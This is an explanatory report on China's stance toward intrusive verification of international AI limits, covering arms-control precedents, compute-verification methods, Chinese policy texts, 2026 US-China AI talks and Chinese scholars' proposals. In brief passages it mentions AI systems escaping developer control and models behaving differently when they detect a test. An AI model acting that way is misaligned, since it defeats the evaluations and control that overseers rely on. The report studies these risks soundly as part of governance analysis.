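# China's Positions on Intrusive Verification of AI Limits

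## What is intrusive verification, and how has China treated it in arms control?

Intrusive verification means checking compliance with an international agreement through access to a state's territory, facilities, equipment or confidential information. In nuclear and chemical arms control, it usually involves inspectors at a plant or test site. For artificial intelligence (AI), it could involve foreign inspectors in a data centre, monitoring devices attached to computer chips, or tests on a company's unreleased models. American and Chinese developers build most frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems), so a limit on its development would need both governments to take part, and each would want evidence that the other was complying.

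No treaty yet provides for inspecting AI development, so the evidence about China's attitude is indirect. Official documents state policy, Chinese scholars give their own views, and outside analysts draw inferences that may be wrong. If an official text does not mention inspection, that does not mean China rejects it. The longest record is China's conduct in earlier arms control. That record is mixed, although China is commonly seen as simply disliking inspectors.

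### From satellites to model weights

Verification is any process that gives one party evidence of whether another is keeping an agreement. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, add that it typically works by detecting violations. How intrusive it has to be depends on what needs checking. Suppose two states agree that nobody may use more than 10^27 arithmetic operations to train one AI model. (Training is the stage at which a model learns from data.) *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of enforcement methods, calls such a ceiling a compute threshold. The compute of a training run is a simple product:

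operations = number of chips × top speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved × time

A cluster of 100,000 chips, each running at 40% of its peak 10^15 operations per second, would reach the ceiling in about 290 days. To check whether a rival has stayed under the ceiling, a state has to learn how many chips the rival owns and how they were used. The table ranks ways to learn this from least to most intrusive.

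| Form of verification | What it reveals | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Watching from outside | Large buildings, power supply and cooling, hence a rough guess at chip numbers | Little that a rival could not collect anyway |
| Declarations | The chips a state admits to owning, their location and their reported use | The size and whereabouts of national computing capacity |
| Records made by chips or network equipment | Which chips worked together, when and for how long | Traffic that carries models, data and code; a foreign device may also hide a back door |
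| Cryptographic proofs | Whether a declared run matches the developer's claims about it | Little if the method and hardware are sound, a great deal if they are not |
| Inspectors in a data centre | The real number and type of chips, and how cables connect them | Site layout, security arrangements, unrelated commercial or military work |
| Access to model weights | What the finished model can do | The model itself |

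Satellite images can reveal a large data centre but not what it is computing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, treats them as a supplement to stronger methods. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret buildings, because developers can spread a training run across many sites and few firms make the chips.

Declarations become useful when a state can account for how it used its chips' time. The forbidden run in the example needs roughly 700 million chip-hours, and the cluster supplies about 876 million in a year. If the owner can show that it used more than 180 million of those hours for something else, too few remain for the run. This argument fails if the state owns undeclared chips or gives a false account of the hours.

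Records are meant to expose false accounts. Chips could log traces of their own activity, and their response times to servers around the world could show roughly where they are. A separate device could do some of this from outside the chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a design for a gateway that captures a cluster's network traffic for later checking. Baker and colleagues think that some external devices could be fitted to existing chips, whereas security features inside the chip raise the problem that one side may not trust the supplier.

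A cryptographic proof aims to confirm a claim without disclosing the information behind it. A developer might publish digital fingerprints of its data and partly trained models, which are short numbers that commit it to specific contents without revealing them. A verifier could then re-run selected pieces of the training in a facility that both sides trust and compare the results, though Scher and Thiergart call such a facility "a tall order". A good proof discloses less than raw records do, but it ranks above them here because it concerns the contents of the training run, which a flaw in the proof would expose.

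Inspectors could count chips, install cameras and check that declared chips stay where they are, all without new technology. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for new institutions, would limit such visits to the largest clusters and design them to protect trade secrets. Access to model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model, is the most intrusive measure because anyone who copies the weights has the model. Verifying a compute ceiling might never require that access, but verifying a ban on a dangerous capability would probably require some test of the model. Secure hardware could in principle run agreed tests without handing over the weights, though Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips would resist a determined state.

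The verification methods that would embarrass a state least are also the least ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates most of the mechanisms best suited to a treaty as still needing research, and finds that those available now would be of limited use in one. Scher and Thiergart conclude that physical access can often replace missing technology. An agreement reached soon would therefore rely on site visits. Whether China would admit inspectors is a political question that *How to Catch a GPU* explicitly does not address.

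### The test-ban talks

The best evidence for Chinese wariness comes from the negotiations over the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, held at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva between 1994 and 1996. The treaty forbids all nuclear explosions. A worldwide network of sensors monitors for them, and a state that suspects a test may request an on-site inspection. Negotiators saw no need for routine visits, so inspections would happen only when a state suspected a test.

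*Unfinished Business* (Johnson, 2009), a history of the nuclear test-ban talks by a disarmament campaigner who reported on them from Geneva, puts China at the opposite extreme from the United States on inspections. The United States wanted inspectors to arrive quickly, before aftershocks faded and radioactive gases dispersed. China feared espionage and interference in its sovereign affairs, so it wanted inspections to be a rare last resort, after up to three days of compulsory consultation and up to three weeks of consideration and preparation. Inspectors on that timetable could easily have missed xenon-133, a telltale gas that disappears after two weeks, as China's own experts had pointed out.

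China and the United States disagreed just as sharply over national technical means, a state's own tools for watching others from outside. The United States wanted to be able to base inspection requests on any data, including intelligence, while China wanted requests to rest only on the treaty's shared sensor network. China considered national technical means "inherently selective, arbitrary and subjective", and said that it had itself been a victim of false American intelligence. Its ambassador, Sha Zukang, spoke of a self-appointed "world police". China evidently objected less to surveillance from space than to who owned the satellites, since it also proposed that the treaty have its own internationally funded satellites, an idea that most delegations thought far too expensive.

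China lost most of this argument. The final text allows requests based on the shared network, on national technical means or on both, if states gather the information in line with international law. Johnson reports that negotiators understood this condition to exclude espionage. The dispute still matters for AI because *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Western researchers, gives a central place to American and Chinese national technical means and borrows its wording from Cold War missile treaties.

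China did better on the voting rule. A 51-member Executive Council decides on each inspection request, and the delegations disagreed over whether an inspection should go ahead unless the Council stopped it (a "red light") or only if the Council approved it (a "green light"). The chair of the talks, Jaap Ramaker, proposed approval by a simple majority of 26 votes, which the United States was willing to accept. Sha argued that launching an inspection was a matter of substance and needed two thirds, or 34 votes, and he warned that China would not sign otherwise. China feared that the United States and its allies would outvote it. In bilateral talks, the two sides settled on at least 30 affirmative votes, halfway between 26 and 34. Accounts sometimes describe this as three fifths, the formula under discussion, but three fifths of 51 is 30.6, slightly more than the treaty requires. FAS's *Article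 IV*, a commentary by the Federation of American Scientists on the treaty's verification article, confirms the figure. It also explains that the default reverses after the inspectors' first progress report, when the inspection continues unless a majority of the Council votes to end it.

China's resistance in the CTBT talks may have been only partly a matter of principle. *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, a sympathetic account from Stanford, names possible abuse of inspections as one of two issues on which the delegation held out late in the talks. Gill and Medeiros (2000), in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*, suspect that China was also partly playing for time. Its military and weapons laboratories wanted more tests, and it carried out six between June 1994 and July 1996, more than double its usual pace. In June 1996 it announced that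 it would stop after one more test, and soon afterwards it dropped its main objections. Playing for time is a plausible inference from this timing, but it does not explain everything, since China kept fighting over the voting rule almost to the end.

India, Pakistan and Israel, like China, wanted inspections to be rare, and Israel sought the right to exclude sensitive facilities. The United States had also backed away from intrusive inspections a few years earlier. In 1984 it proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections for chemical weapons, but when the Soviet Union accepted the principle, Washington raised objections of its own and proposed something much weaker.

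China signed the test-ban treaty in September 1996 but has not ratified it, and the treaty is not in force. No state has faced a Council vote. China has meanwhile helped prepare the system. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported that China donated two Chinese-made gas detectors for a large inspection exercise in 2014.

### Inspectors in chemical plants and reactors

By contrast, China has accepted many on-site inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The State Council Information Office's white paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), counts 701 inspections in China by the end of 2024, 508 of them at civilian industrial sites. It states that China has received more inspections than any other party. *China's Non-Proliferation Policy and Measures* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, puts the total above 726 by July 2025.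 These are China's own figures, but the inspections were carried out by an international body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which keeps its own records.

The convention provides for routine and challenge inspections. In a routine inspection, which requires no accusation, inspectors visit a facility that the state has declared and check the declaration against what they find. In a challenge inspection, one state suspects another of a violation and asks for inspectors at short notice, possibly at a place that the accused state never declared. The inspected state may use "managed access", which lets it shield equipment and papers unrelated to the convention while showing enough to answer the accusation.

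China's total is large partly because its chemical industry is large. The Information Office says that China has more declared industrial facilities than any other party, and does not mention any challenge inspections among the 701. According to Johnson, China was among the states that gave guarded approval during the negotiations to the weaker American proposal on challenge inspections, before a compromise restored some of the inspections' force. China then ratified the convention, which includes challenge inspections. The record shows that China can accept foreign inspectors at commercial sites, year after year, under rules fixed in advance. It is much weaker evidence of how China would receive inspectors who came because a rival had accused it.

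Civilian nuclear power fits the same pattern. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, China is a recognised nuclear-weapon state and may choose which facilities to open to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reports in *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026) that China has submitted 30, including power reactors and a uranium enrichment plant. China was also the first nuclear-weapon state to bring into force an Additional Protocol, which supplements its basic agreement with the IAEA. These arrangements do not cover the facilities that make its weapons.

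### Treaties that do not exist yet

China's stated policy also favours strong verification in two other fields. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system, and in the white paper China calls for a legally binding protocol with "an effective verification mechanism". American industry has at times been more reluctant. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, US drug companies lobbied against such a protocol in the 1990s because they feared losing trade secrets. China also supports an internationally verifiable ban on producing fissile material, the uranium and plutonium used in nuclear weapons.

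These commitments deserve some credit, but less than the chemical inspections, because neither instrument exists and China has not yet had to give anything up by supporting them. China also attaches conditions on fissile material. It will negotiate only in the Conference on Disarmament, and it wants every key state to take part.

China's tone changes when it discusses its own nuclear arsenal. In the white paper, it says nuclear transparency should be voluntary and suit each country's conditions. It also says "transparency in intentions and policies" has the most practical significance, and cites its no-first-use pledge as the leading example. The April 2026 report goes a little further, warning that "inappropriate transparency may also undermine strategic stability". China gives notice of some missile launches, and in March 2026 it showed foreign diplomats around a disused nuclear plant in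 Chongqing. But it does not offer inspectors a count of its warheads, and it rejects three-way disarmament talks with the United States and Russia as unfair while their arsenals are so much larger.

China accepts disarmament verification in principle. In *Positions and views of the Government of China* (2025), its Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls effective verification useful for building trust, but also "complex and sensitive". The ministry opposes any universal template. It wants each treaty to have its own measures, with easier tasks done first and decisions made by consensus.

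### Why the wariness, and what critics reply

Four reasons for China's resistance to intrusive verification recur in the record. The first two are sovereignty and espionage, which China raised openly in Geneva. An inspector allowed into a sensitive site to look for one thing can notice others, a worry every nuclear power shares.

The third is unequal treatment. Rules that look neutral can favour whoever has the best satellites or the most allies on a council. This explains much about the test-ban talks, including China's readiness to pay for shared satellites while refusing evidence from American ones. It also fits the white paper's language about "double standards".

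The fourth reason is that openness may hurt the weaker side more. A country with a small nuclear force relies partly on its enemy not knowing how many missiles it has or where they are. If both sides published everything, the stronger side would benefit more because it would learn where to aim, while the weaker side would mainly confirm its disadvantage. Chinese officials say, more cautiously, that levels of transparency should differ because forces differ in size. The outside analysts Gill and Medeiros traced the military's reluctance to a tradition of hiding capabilities as a form of deterrence, and to fear of revealing its strengths and weaknesses. They found the Foreign Ministry more willing to give up some secrecy for the sake of China's reputation, and the ministry's view prevailed on the test ban.

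Critics reply that secrecy can increase the threat a state faces, because rival military planners who cannot see what it possesses have to allow for the worst and may order more weapons than an accurate count would have justified. Declared intentions do not solve this, because inspectors cannot check a promise and a government can withdraw it overnight. Gill and Medeiros describe the milder form of the argument, that transparency eases suspicion, as a predominantly Western view. But they also record Chinese experience that supports it. Foreign governments received China's first arms control white paper, in 1995, more warmly than Chinese officials had expected, and Chinese diplomats began to press for a fuller one. Baker and colleagues apply similar reasoning to AI when they warn that states may refuse to limit themselves if they cannot trust others to do the same.

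Neither argument holds in every case. The case for secrecy is strong for mobile missiles, whose value depends on nobody knowing where they are, and for model weights, which lose much of their value once a rival has a copy. It is much weaker for very large data centres, which satellites can find whether or not their owners declare them.

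## What has China's government said about limiting AI and checking the limits?

China's main official texts on AI governance do not propose a ceiling on AI development or discuss foreign inspectors in data centres, but they do not reject either idea. The government has called for risk-based testing, human control of AI and a leading role for the United Nations (UN). American officials have been no more forthcoming about verification in their talks with China, and in November 2026 President Trump spoke out against regulation that would hold AI back.

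### The 2023 Initiative

Xi Jinping, China's president, announced a Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, according to the *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). China's ambassador to the UN forwarded it to the Secretary-General with a *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023). The full text, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), is a non-binding list of principles, but Chinese officials still cite it.

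In the ministry's document, sovereignty is mainly a rule for exporters. Countries should "respect other countries' national sovereignty" and obey local laws when they supply AI products and services, and nobody should use AI to manipulate opinion or interfere in another state's politics. The ministry evidently had foreign technology in mind, not foreign inspectors. A negotiator could cite the same principle to keep inspectors out, although China has let foreign inspectors into its chemical plants.

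In the passage closest to verification, China calls for "a testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels". It also wants developers to keep AI under human control at all times and build systems that can be "reviewed, monitored, and traced". The ministry does not say who would review them. Since it addresses the sentence about review to research and development organisations, it probably means domestic regulation, in which developers answer to their own government. The wording would also allow an international reviewer, but China has not proposed one there.

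China also supports discussions at the UN on establishing "an international institution to govern AI". This commits China only to discussions, and leaves open whether the institution would publish reports or send out inspectors, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does. The ministry wants governance to advance gradually and by consensus, the position it also takes on disarmament verification. If every member must agree before inspectors travel, the accused state can block the inspection.

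Two further clauses of the Initiative would affect how China views any AI limit. One says all countries should have "equal rights to develop and use AI". The other opposes technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures", which in practice include American export controls on advanced chips. A freeze on all new frontier models would preserve the American lead, while a common ceiling on training compute would let Chinese developers catch up, but only if they could get enough chips. China might therefore want relief from chip controls in return for accepting a ceiling, although the Initiative contains no such offer.

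The ministry's support for open-source AI has the side effect of making some verification possible without site visits, because foreign laboratories can test a model once its developer publishes the weights. These tests reveal nothing about the models a developer keeps private, and nobody can recall a published model that turns out to be dangerous.

### The 2025 Action Plan

China released a longer document, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), at the World AI Conference on 26 July 2025. The plan lists "respecting national sovereignty" as one of its general principles, this time without tying it to exports. Much of the plan concerns growth. China wants countries to build data centres and computing capacity faster, remove technology barriers and help poorer states adopt AI. The plan includes no ceiling on the very largest training runs and no international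 inspection, although faster construction would not necessarily conflict with such a ceiling.

The tenth of its thirteen points, on safety, proposes timely risk assessments, a testing and evaluation system, shared information about risks and threats, and preparation for emergencies. China also wants to explore "traceability management systems" for AI services, to prevent misuse. An investigator might use such a system to trace a fraudulent video to the service that produced it. Verifying a limit on training compute would instead require tracing a finished model to the chips that trained it.

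The plan is more concrete about institutions than the Initiative, but less ambitious. China backs two UN bodies, an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel assesses evidence and the dialogue is a forum for discussion, so neither carries out inspections.

The proposal for "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment" sounds the most like verification. Under mutual recognition, countries agree on what a test must cover and accept results from each other's laboratories. Trade officials already use this method for goods such as telecommunications equipment, so that a manufacturer can test a product once at home instead of again in every market. For AI, a Chinese laboratory might test whether a model helps users make a biological weapon, and a foreign regulator would accept the laboratory's certificate without seeing the model.

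Mutual recognition works well against a careless or dishonest company, because the laboratory and the government behind it want to catch the fault. It offers little protection against a dishonest government, which could pressure the laboratory or keep a secret model out of testing. Inspection is designed for that case, since the inspectors answer to another state or to an international body.

Mutual recognition could still make stronger checks easier to set up later. Governments would have to agree on tests and on what counts as a dangerous result, and some existing schemes include visits by foreign assessors who check that a laboratory is competent. But China lists the idea under help for developing countries, alongside joint laboratories and training programmes, so its officials were probably not thinking about checks between rivals.

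### Military AI in the white paper

In November 2025, China's State Council Information Office released an arms control white paper with a section on military AI. China wants humans to control all relevant weapons systems and bear final responsibility for them. It also wants an international framework based on broad consensus, with the UN in a central role, and says it will not enter an AI arms race. The section does not describe any way for one state to check another's conduct.

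The paper leaves verification out of its sections on all three "emerging fields", which are AI, outer space and cyberspace. The space section omits it even though China wants a binding treaty against an arms race there. The omission looks deliberate, because China calls for verification elsewhere in the paper, including of deep cuts in the largest nuclear arsenals. But because all three sections share the omission, it is weak evidence of China's position on AI in particular.

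Human control would also be hard to verify. A drone that waits for a person's approval and a drone that fires by itself may differ only in their software, which the operator can change after inspectors leave.

The passage on cyberspace may matter more for data centres. China says every state has the right to exercise jurisdiction over the digital infrastructure and data on its territory, and to protect them from theft and interference. It could invoke that right against inspectors, but jurisdiction also gives a state the authority to let them in.

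### Talks with the United States

China and the United States held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and both called them constructive. China used the talks to protest against American restrictions on its AI industry, and the White House said that it had raised misuse of AI, including by China. In Lima that November, Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published this commitment, which is a limit on AI because it rules out one use, but neither explained how the other could check it. The evidence would be in nuclear command systems, which both governments would be especially reluctant to open to outsiders.

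Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The following week, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two leaders had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance*. The first session took place in September as part of the eighth round of trade consultations, according to a Commerce Ministry spokesman quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The trade talks were a more obvious place to discuss chips than to discuss inspections.

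At the White House on 24 September, Xi urged China and the United States to use their strengths in AI "rather than guarding against each other", to prevent misuse and to maintain human control over the technology, according to *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026) from the state news agency Xinhua. Two days later, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported that the two countries had agreed on a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, with its next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents.

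CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments announced the channel, though they used different terms for the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", while Xinhua continued to use "artificial intelligence".

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech that the channel should let either side warn the other promptly about a serious incident, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. That could help a great deal if, for example, an AI system escaped its developer's control and began attacking computers abroad. But a warning channel carries only what the sender decides to disclose, so neither side could use it to discover what the other was hiding.

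In mid-November, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). On 17 November the outlet described the next round of talks as still to come. Neither government appears to have published an account of that round since, and it is unclear whether the talks took place.

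Xi and Trump met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) forum. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for coordination to guard against safety risks and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". It does not mention military AI. The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision made with AI, and not to let AI take major military action autonomously, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

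That commitment would fit China's white paper well, so it is puzzling that the Chinese account omits it. Xinhua may have left it out because its summary of the meeting was brief. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. None of these Chinese or American accounts mentions verification.

The leaders of China, Russia and the United States also issued a joint statement in Shenzhen. In Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), they promise a dialogue on nuclear risks but do not mention AI. They stress the principle of state consent and warn the International Criminal Court and similar bodies against abusing their jurisdiction. That warning concerns courts rather than inspectors, but it shows that Russia and the United States share China's distrust of outside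 authority.

Trump was the more openly hostile to AI limits. *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (IANS, 2026) reports that he told the APEC leaders the technology's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that Washington would resist measures that stifled it. It quotes him opposing "any form of robust regulation", which would include strict domestic rules. *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), from the Turkish state news agency Anadolu Ajansı, has "globalist regulation" in place of "robust regulation", which points to international rules. On either reading, he was rejecting the sort of agreement that would need verification.

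Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards in July, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). China has therefore been more willing than the United States to endorse international rules in public. It gives up little by doing so while nobody has proposed a specific limit, and neither government has offered to let the other check anything.

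### A warning in the Party's journal

In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the theory journal of the Communist Party's Central Committee, published the essay "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?" It warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

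Party officials read *Qiushi* for guidance, and its editors answer to the Party leadership. Publication there shows that the warning is acceptable at a high level and that other officials can probably repeat it safely, but not that the leadership has decided to act on it. The journal prints Xi's speeches, which state policy, but also essays by officials and scholars, which carry less weight. A law, a government directive or a negotiating proposal would be stronger evidence of a decision to limit AI.

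Fear of losing control gives China a reason to want limits on frontier AI, including in the United States. But it could equally lead the government to tighten its control over Chinese developers, which would not require foreign inspectors.

### The Nvidia H20 dispute

Chinese regulators reacted sharply in 2025 to the possibility of monitoring through hardware. The H20 is an AI chip that the American company Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, with performance limited to comply with US export rules. The US government blocked sales of the chip to China in April and agreed to allow them in July. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" security risks in the chip and submit supporting documents.

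In its notice, the regulator pointed to calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips. One such proposal, the Chip Security Act, was introduced that May and would have required exported chips to include a way to confirm their location. The regulator also said that, according to American AI experts, Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. It gave no technical evidence that the H20 contained either function, and Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors.

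The regulator's complaint combined three very different functions. A location check shows roughly where a chip is. A remote shutdown gives someone control over the chip, and a back door may let them read or alter what it is computing. Verifying a compute limit might require location checks, but it does not require remote shutdown or back doors.

The episode is weak evidence of how China would treat a monitoring device that both countries had designed. The American proposal would have let the United States locate chips in China without giving China any information about chips in the United States. Its purpose was to enforce export controls that China opposes, and Chinese engineers would have had no part in the design. A treaty could require the same devices in both countries, let each side take samples apart before installation, and give both sides the resulting records. In the test-ban talks,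 China drew a similar distinction between American satellites and jointly owned ones.

Commercial motives make the dispute even harder to interpret. China wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, and a security scare about a foreign product serves that aim. AsiaOne reports that in November 2026 Bessent remarked on a "paucity of orders" from China for the H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip, and attributed it to China's effort to build its own supply.

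A treaty would not fully remove the regulator's suspicion. Whichever country makes the monitoring device, the other will check it for hidden functions, as American officials surely would if a Chinese-made device were going into an American data centre. As Chinese developers switch to Chinese chips, tracking functions in American chips will cover less of their work, and monitoring the rest through hardware would require Beijing's consent.

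## What do Chinese scholars say about verifying AI limits?

Chinese scholars disagree about how far states can verify AI limits, and about whether to try before relations improve. None of them speaks for the government, though some work close to it. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) carries out research for the Ministry of Foreign Affairs and other ministries, according to its essay collection *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Officials may therefore read what CISS researchers propose, but a published essay does not show that officials agree with it.

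### Verification before trust

Dong Ting, an associate professor at CISS, makes the most direct case for verification. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026) rejects the common advice that China and the United States should rebuild trust before cooperating. Cold War rivals used seismic monitoring, satellite images and on-site inspections before they trusted each other, so that neither had to rely on the other's good intentions. Dong wants scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere to develop similar methods for AI while trust is still scarce.

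Under her proposals, a model would be rigorously tested before release for its most worrying abilities, such as writing attack code, spreading dangerous knowledge or deceiving people. Third parties would run tests that others could repeat. After release, tamper-evident records would show which model ran, what tools it used and what it did. In such records, each new entry often includes a short digital fingerprint of the entry before it. If someone alters an old entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in the next entry, and an outsider who holds the latest fingerprint can detect the change. But this method cannot reveal an action that the developer never recorded.

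Dong also points out that a mathematical proof can sometimes settle whether code written by a model behaves as claimed. But proving that a program encrypts messages correctly, for example, does not show that the model that wrote it is safe.

Cryptographic proofs matter most to her argument. A developer could publish a fingerprint of its model's weights and later prove a statement of this kind:

*there are weights w that match the published fingerprint and turn input x into output y*

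The verifier learns nothing about w except that the statement is true. A developer could use such proofs to show that the model the public is using is the same one that passed a safety test.

Dong complains that American institutions now write most of the standards, for products that American firms build. Her example is Mythos, a model that Anthropic first offered only to selected institutions in April 2026. She thinks access depends more on geopolitical camp than on safety record, and that terms such as "safety case" (a structured argument that a system is safe) now also serve as tools of industrial policy. She accepts that the dangers are real and that a public safety pledge from China would not reassure Washington without outside verification.

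Her essay gives no example of an American evaluation that reached a wrong result to benefit an American firm. Negotiators would still have to deal with the suspicion, which applies to Chinese tests too, and neither country's existing tests would serve as a neutral standard. In 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, found that Chinese evaluations concentrate on compliance with domestic laws and values, while foreign ones give more weight to frontier risks, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the research organisation Concordia AI.

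Dong concedes that the benchmarks and tools are unsettled, and that states will go on arguing about where to draw red lines and where test data should come from. She also accepts that arms control inspections offer only limited guidance, because AI models are opaque, change quickly and may behave differently when they detect a test. She concludes that verification has to be continuous, independent and jointly designed. She does not propose capping training compute or placing foreign inspectors in Chinese data centres, and the tests she proposes would catch a dangerous model only if its developer submitted it.

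### Starting with easier subjects

Sun Chenghao, a fellow at the same centre, is more cautious. *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (Sun, 2026) lists verification among the obstacles to military talks, along with a lack of strategic trust and the secrecy around nuclear weapons. Sun advises both governments to deepen the principles they already share before attempting "substantive military dialogues or technical cooperation". They could ask Britain, France and Russia to join their commitment to human control of nuclear weapons, and later extend it to other strategic weapons. Outside military affairs, he would begin with risks that neither country can handle alone, such as loss of control over advanced AI or its use by terrorists.

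Sun writes about nuclear command systems and Dong about commercial models, so their subjects only partly overlap, but they still disagree about when to do the hardest technical work. Sun would postpone it because of distrust, while Dong thinks distrust makes it necessary. Sun's approach is easier to begin, but it could produce a long list of principles that nobody can check.

Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, takes a view closer to Sun's. Xiao (2026) writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the main obstacles to cooperation against misuse are "less technical than political". She recommends emergency contact points and a technical working group that would compare evaluation methods, testing before release and incident reporting. She also criticises her own government for not setting out a clear public agenda for the AI dialogue, which left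 the United States to shape many of the proposed topics.

Qi Haotian of Peking University proposes a much narrower use of verification. In an essay for the CISS collection, he suggests a channel through which each side could find out whether a dangerous AI anomaly is "real, local, degraded, spoofed, or spreading". The two sides would agree in advance on what to exchange, including the time of the incident, the sector affected, signs of deception and the steps taken to contain it. He does not want the channel to assign blame. Such a channel might prevent a panicked response to an accident, but it would verify only events that one side had already noticed, and a secret training run might never cause a noticeable event. Qi mentions limited sharing of testing practices only as something for the future.

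### Doubts about verifying military AI

Ding Yi of Shanghai University of Political Science and Law and Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University make the most developed Chinese argument that AI is hard to verify. In *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击*, an article on how American military AI affects strategic stability, Ding and Jiang (2025) accept that secrecy can feed an arms race, a belief that Gill and Medeiros associated mainly with the West, and they do not object to transparency. But they worry that the usual remedies, explaining one's intentions and letting others check one's hardware, work badly for AI.

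Intentions are hard to read because many AI systems serve both attack and defence. A drone can watch a border or strike across it, and missile defences may support a policy of launching nuclear weapons on warning of an attack. Ding and Jiang then give four reasons why inspection is difficult:

- Inspectors learned their trade on nuclear material, test sites and missile launchers, but military AI consists largely of software, which a state can hide in ordinary computing facilities.
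- Companies update their systems so often that an assessment soon goes out of date.
- Inspectors who gain access to a system may still not understand its training or its parameters.
- A system built to withstand hostile conditions may conceal its real purpose and abilities from inspectors.

They also note that private companies develop much of the technology. A nuclear agreement could focus on governments and the institutions they controlled, but an agreement on military AI would also have to cover arms manufacturers, internet companies and data firms. More participants make verification more complicated and violations more likely.

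These arguments are strong for weapons but weaker for a ceiling on training compute. A state can copy targeting software onto a drone in minutes, but it cannot train a frontier model without a very large number of chips. An inspector can count chips and the hours they run without understanding the model's parameters, and a software update does not change the count. The fourth argument, as Ding and Jiang put it, is the least convincing, because a system can withstand interference without hiding anything. Dong's observation that models may recognise a test is better support for the same worry. Such recognition is a serious problem for any ban on dangerous capabilities, because inspectors would have to rely on the model's behaviour as evidence.

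Western researchers divide the problem in much the same way. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) describes workable approaches to some agreements but predicts severe political difficulty over detailed rules for mobile AI devices such as weapons. James Andrew Lewis, an American who has negotiated with China, rejected arms control as a framework for AI at this stage. He cited different perceptions of risk and a lack of the data negotiators would need, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

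Ding and Jiang prefer measures that do not depend on inspection. They want both countries to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, test related systems strictly, give notice of sensitive operations and not attack AI in each other's nuclear systems. They also want China to strengthen its own AI-enabled forces. Each government could do most of this without admitting inspectors, but neither could confirm that the other had done so.

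Jiang took the same approach in 2026 as a participant in the dialogue between CISS and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. In this Track II dialogue, scholars and former officials talk without negotiating for their governments. It held 14 rounds between October 2019 and June 2026. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that Jiang proposed that AI should never decide independently to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He also wanted protection for energy, finance and healthcare systems, and a military hotline for AI incidents. Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposed that only humans should be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command or strategically important infrastructure.

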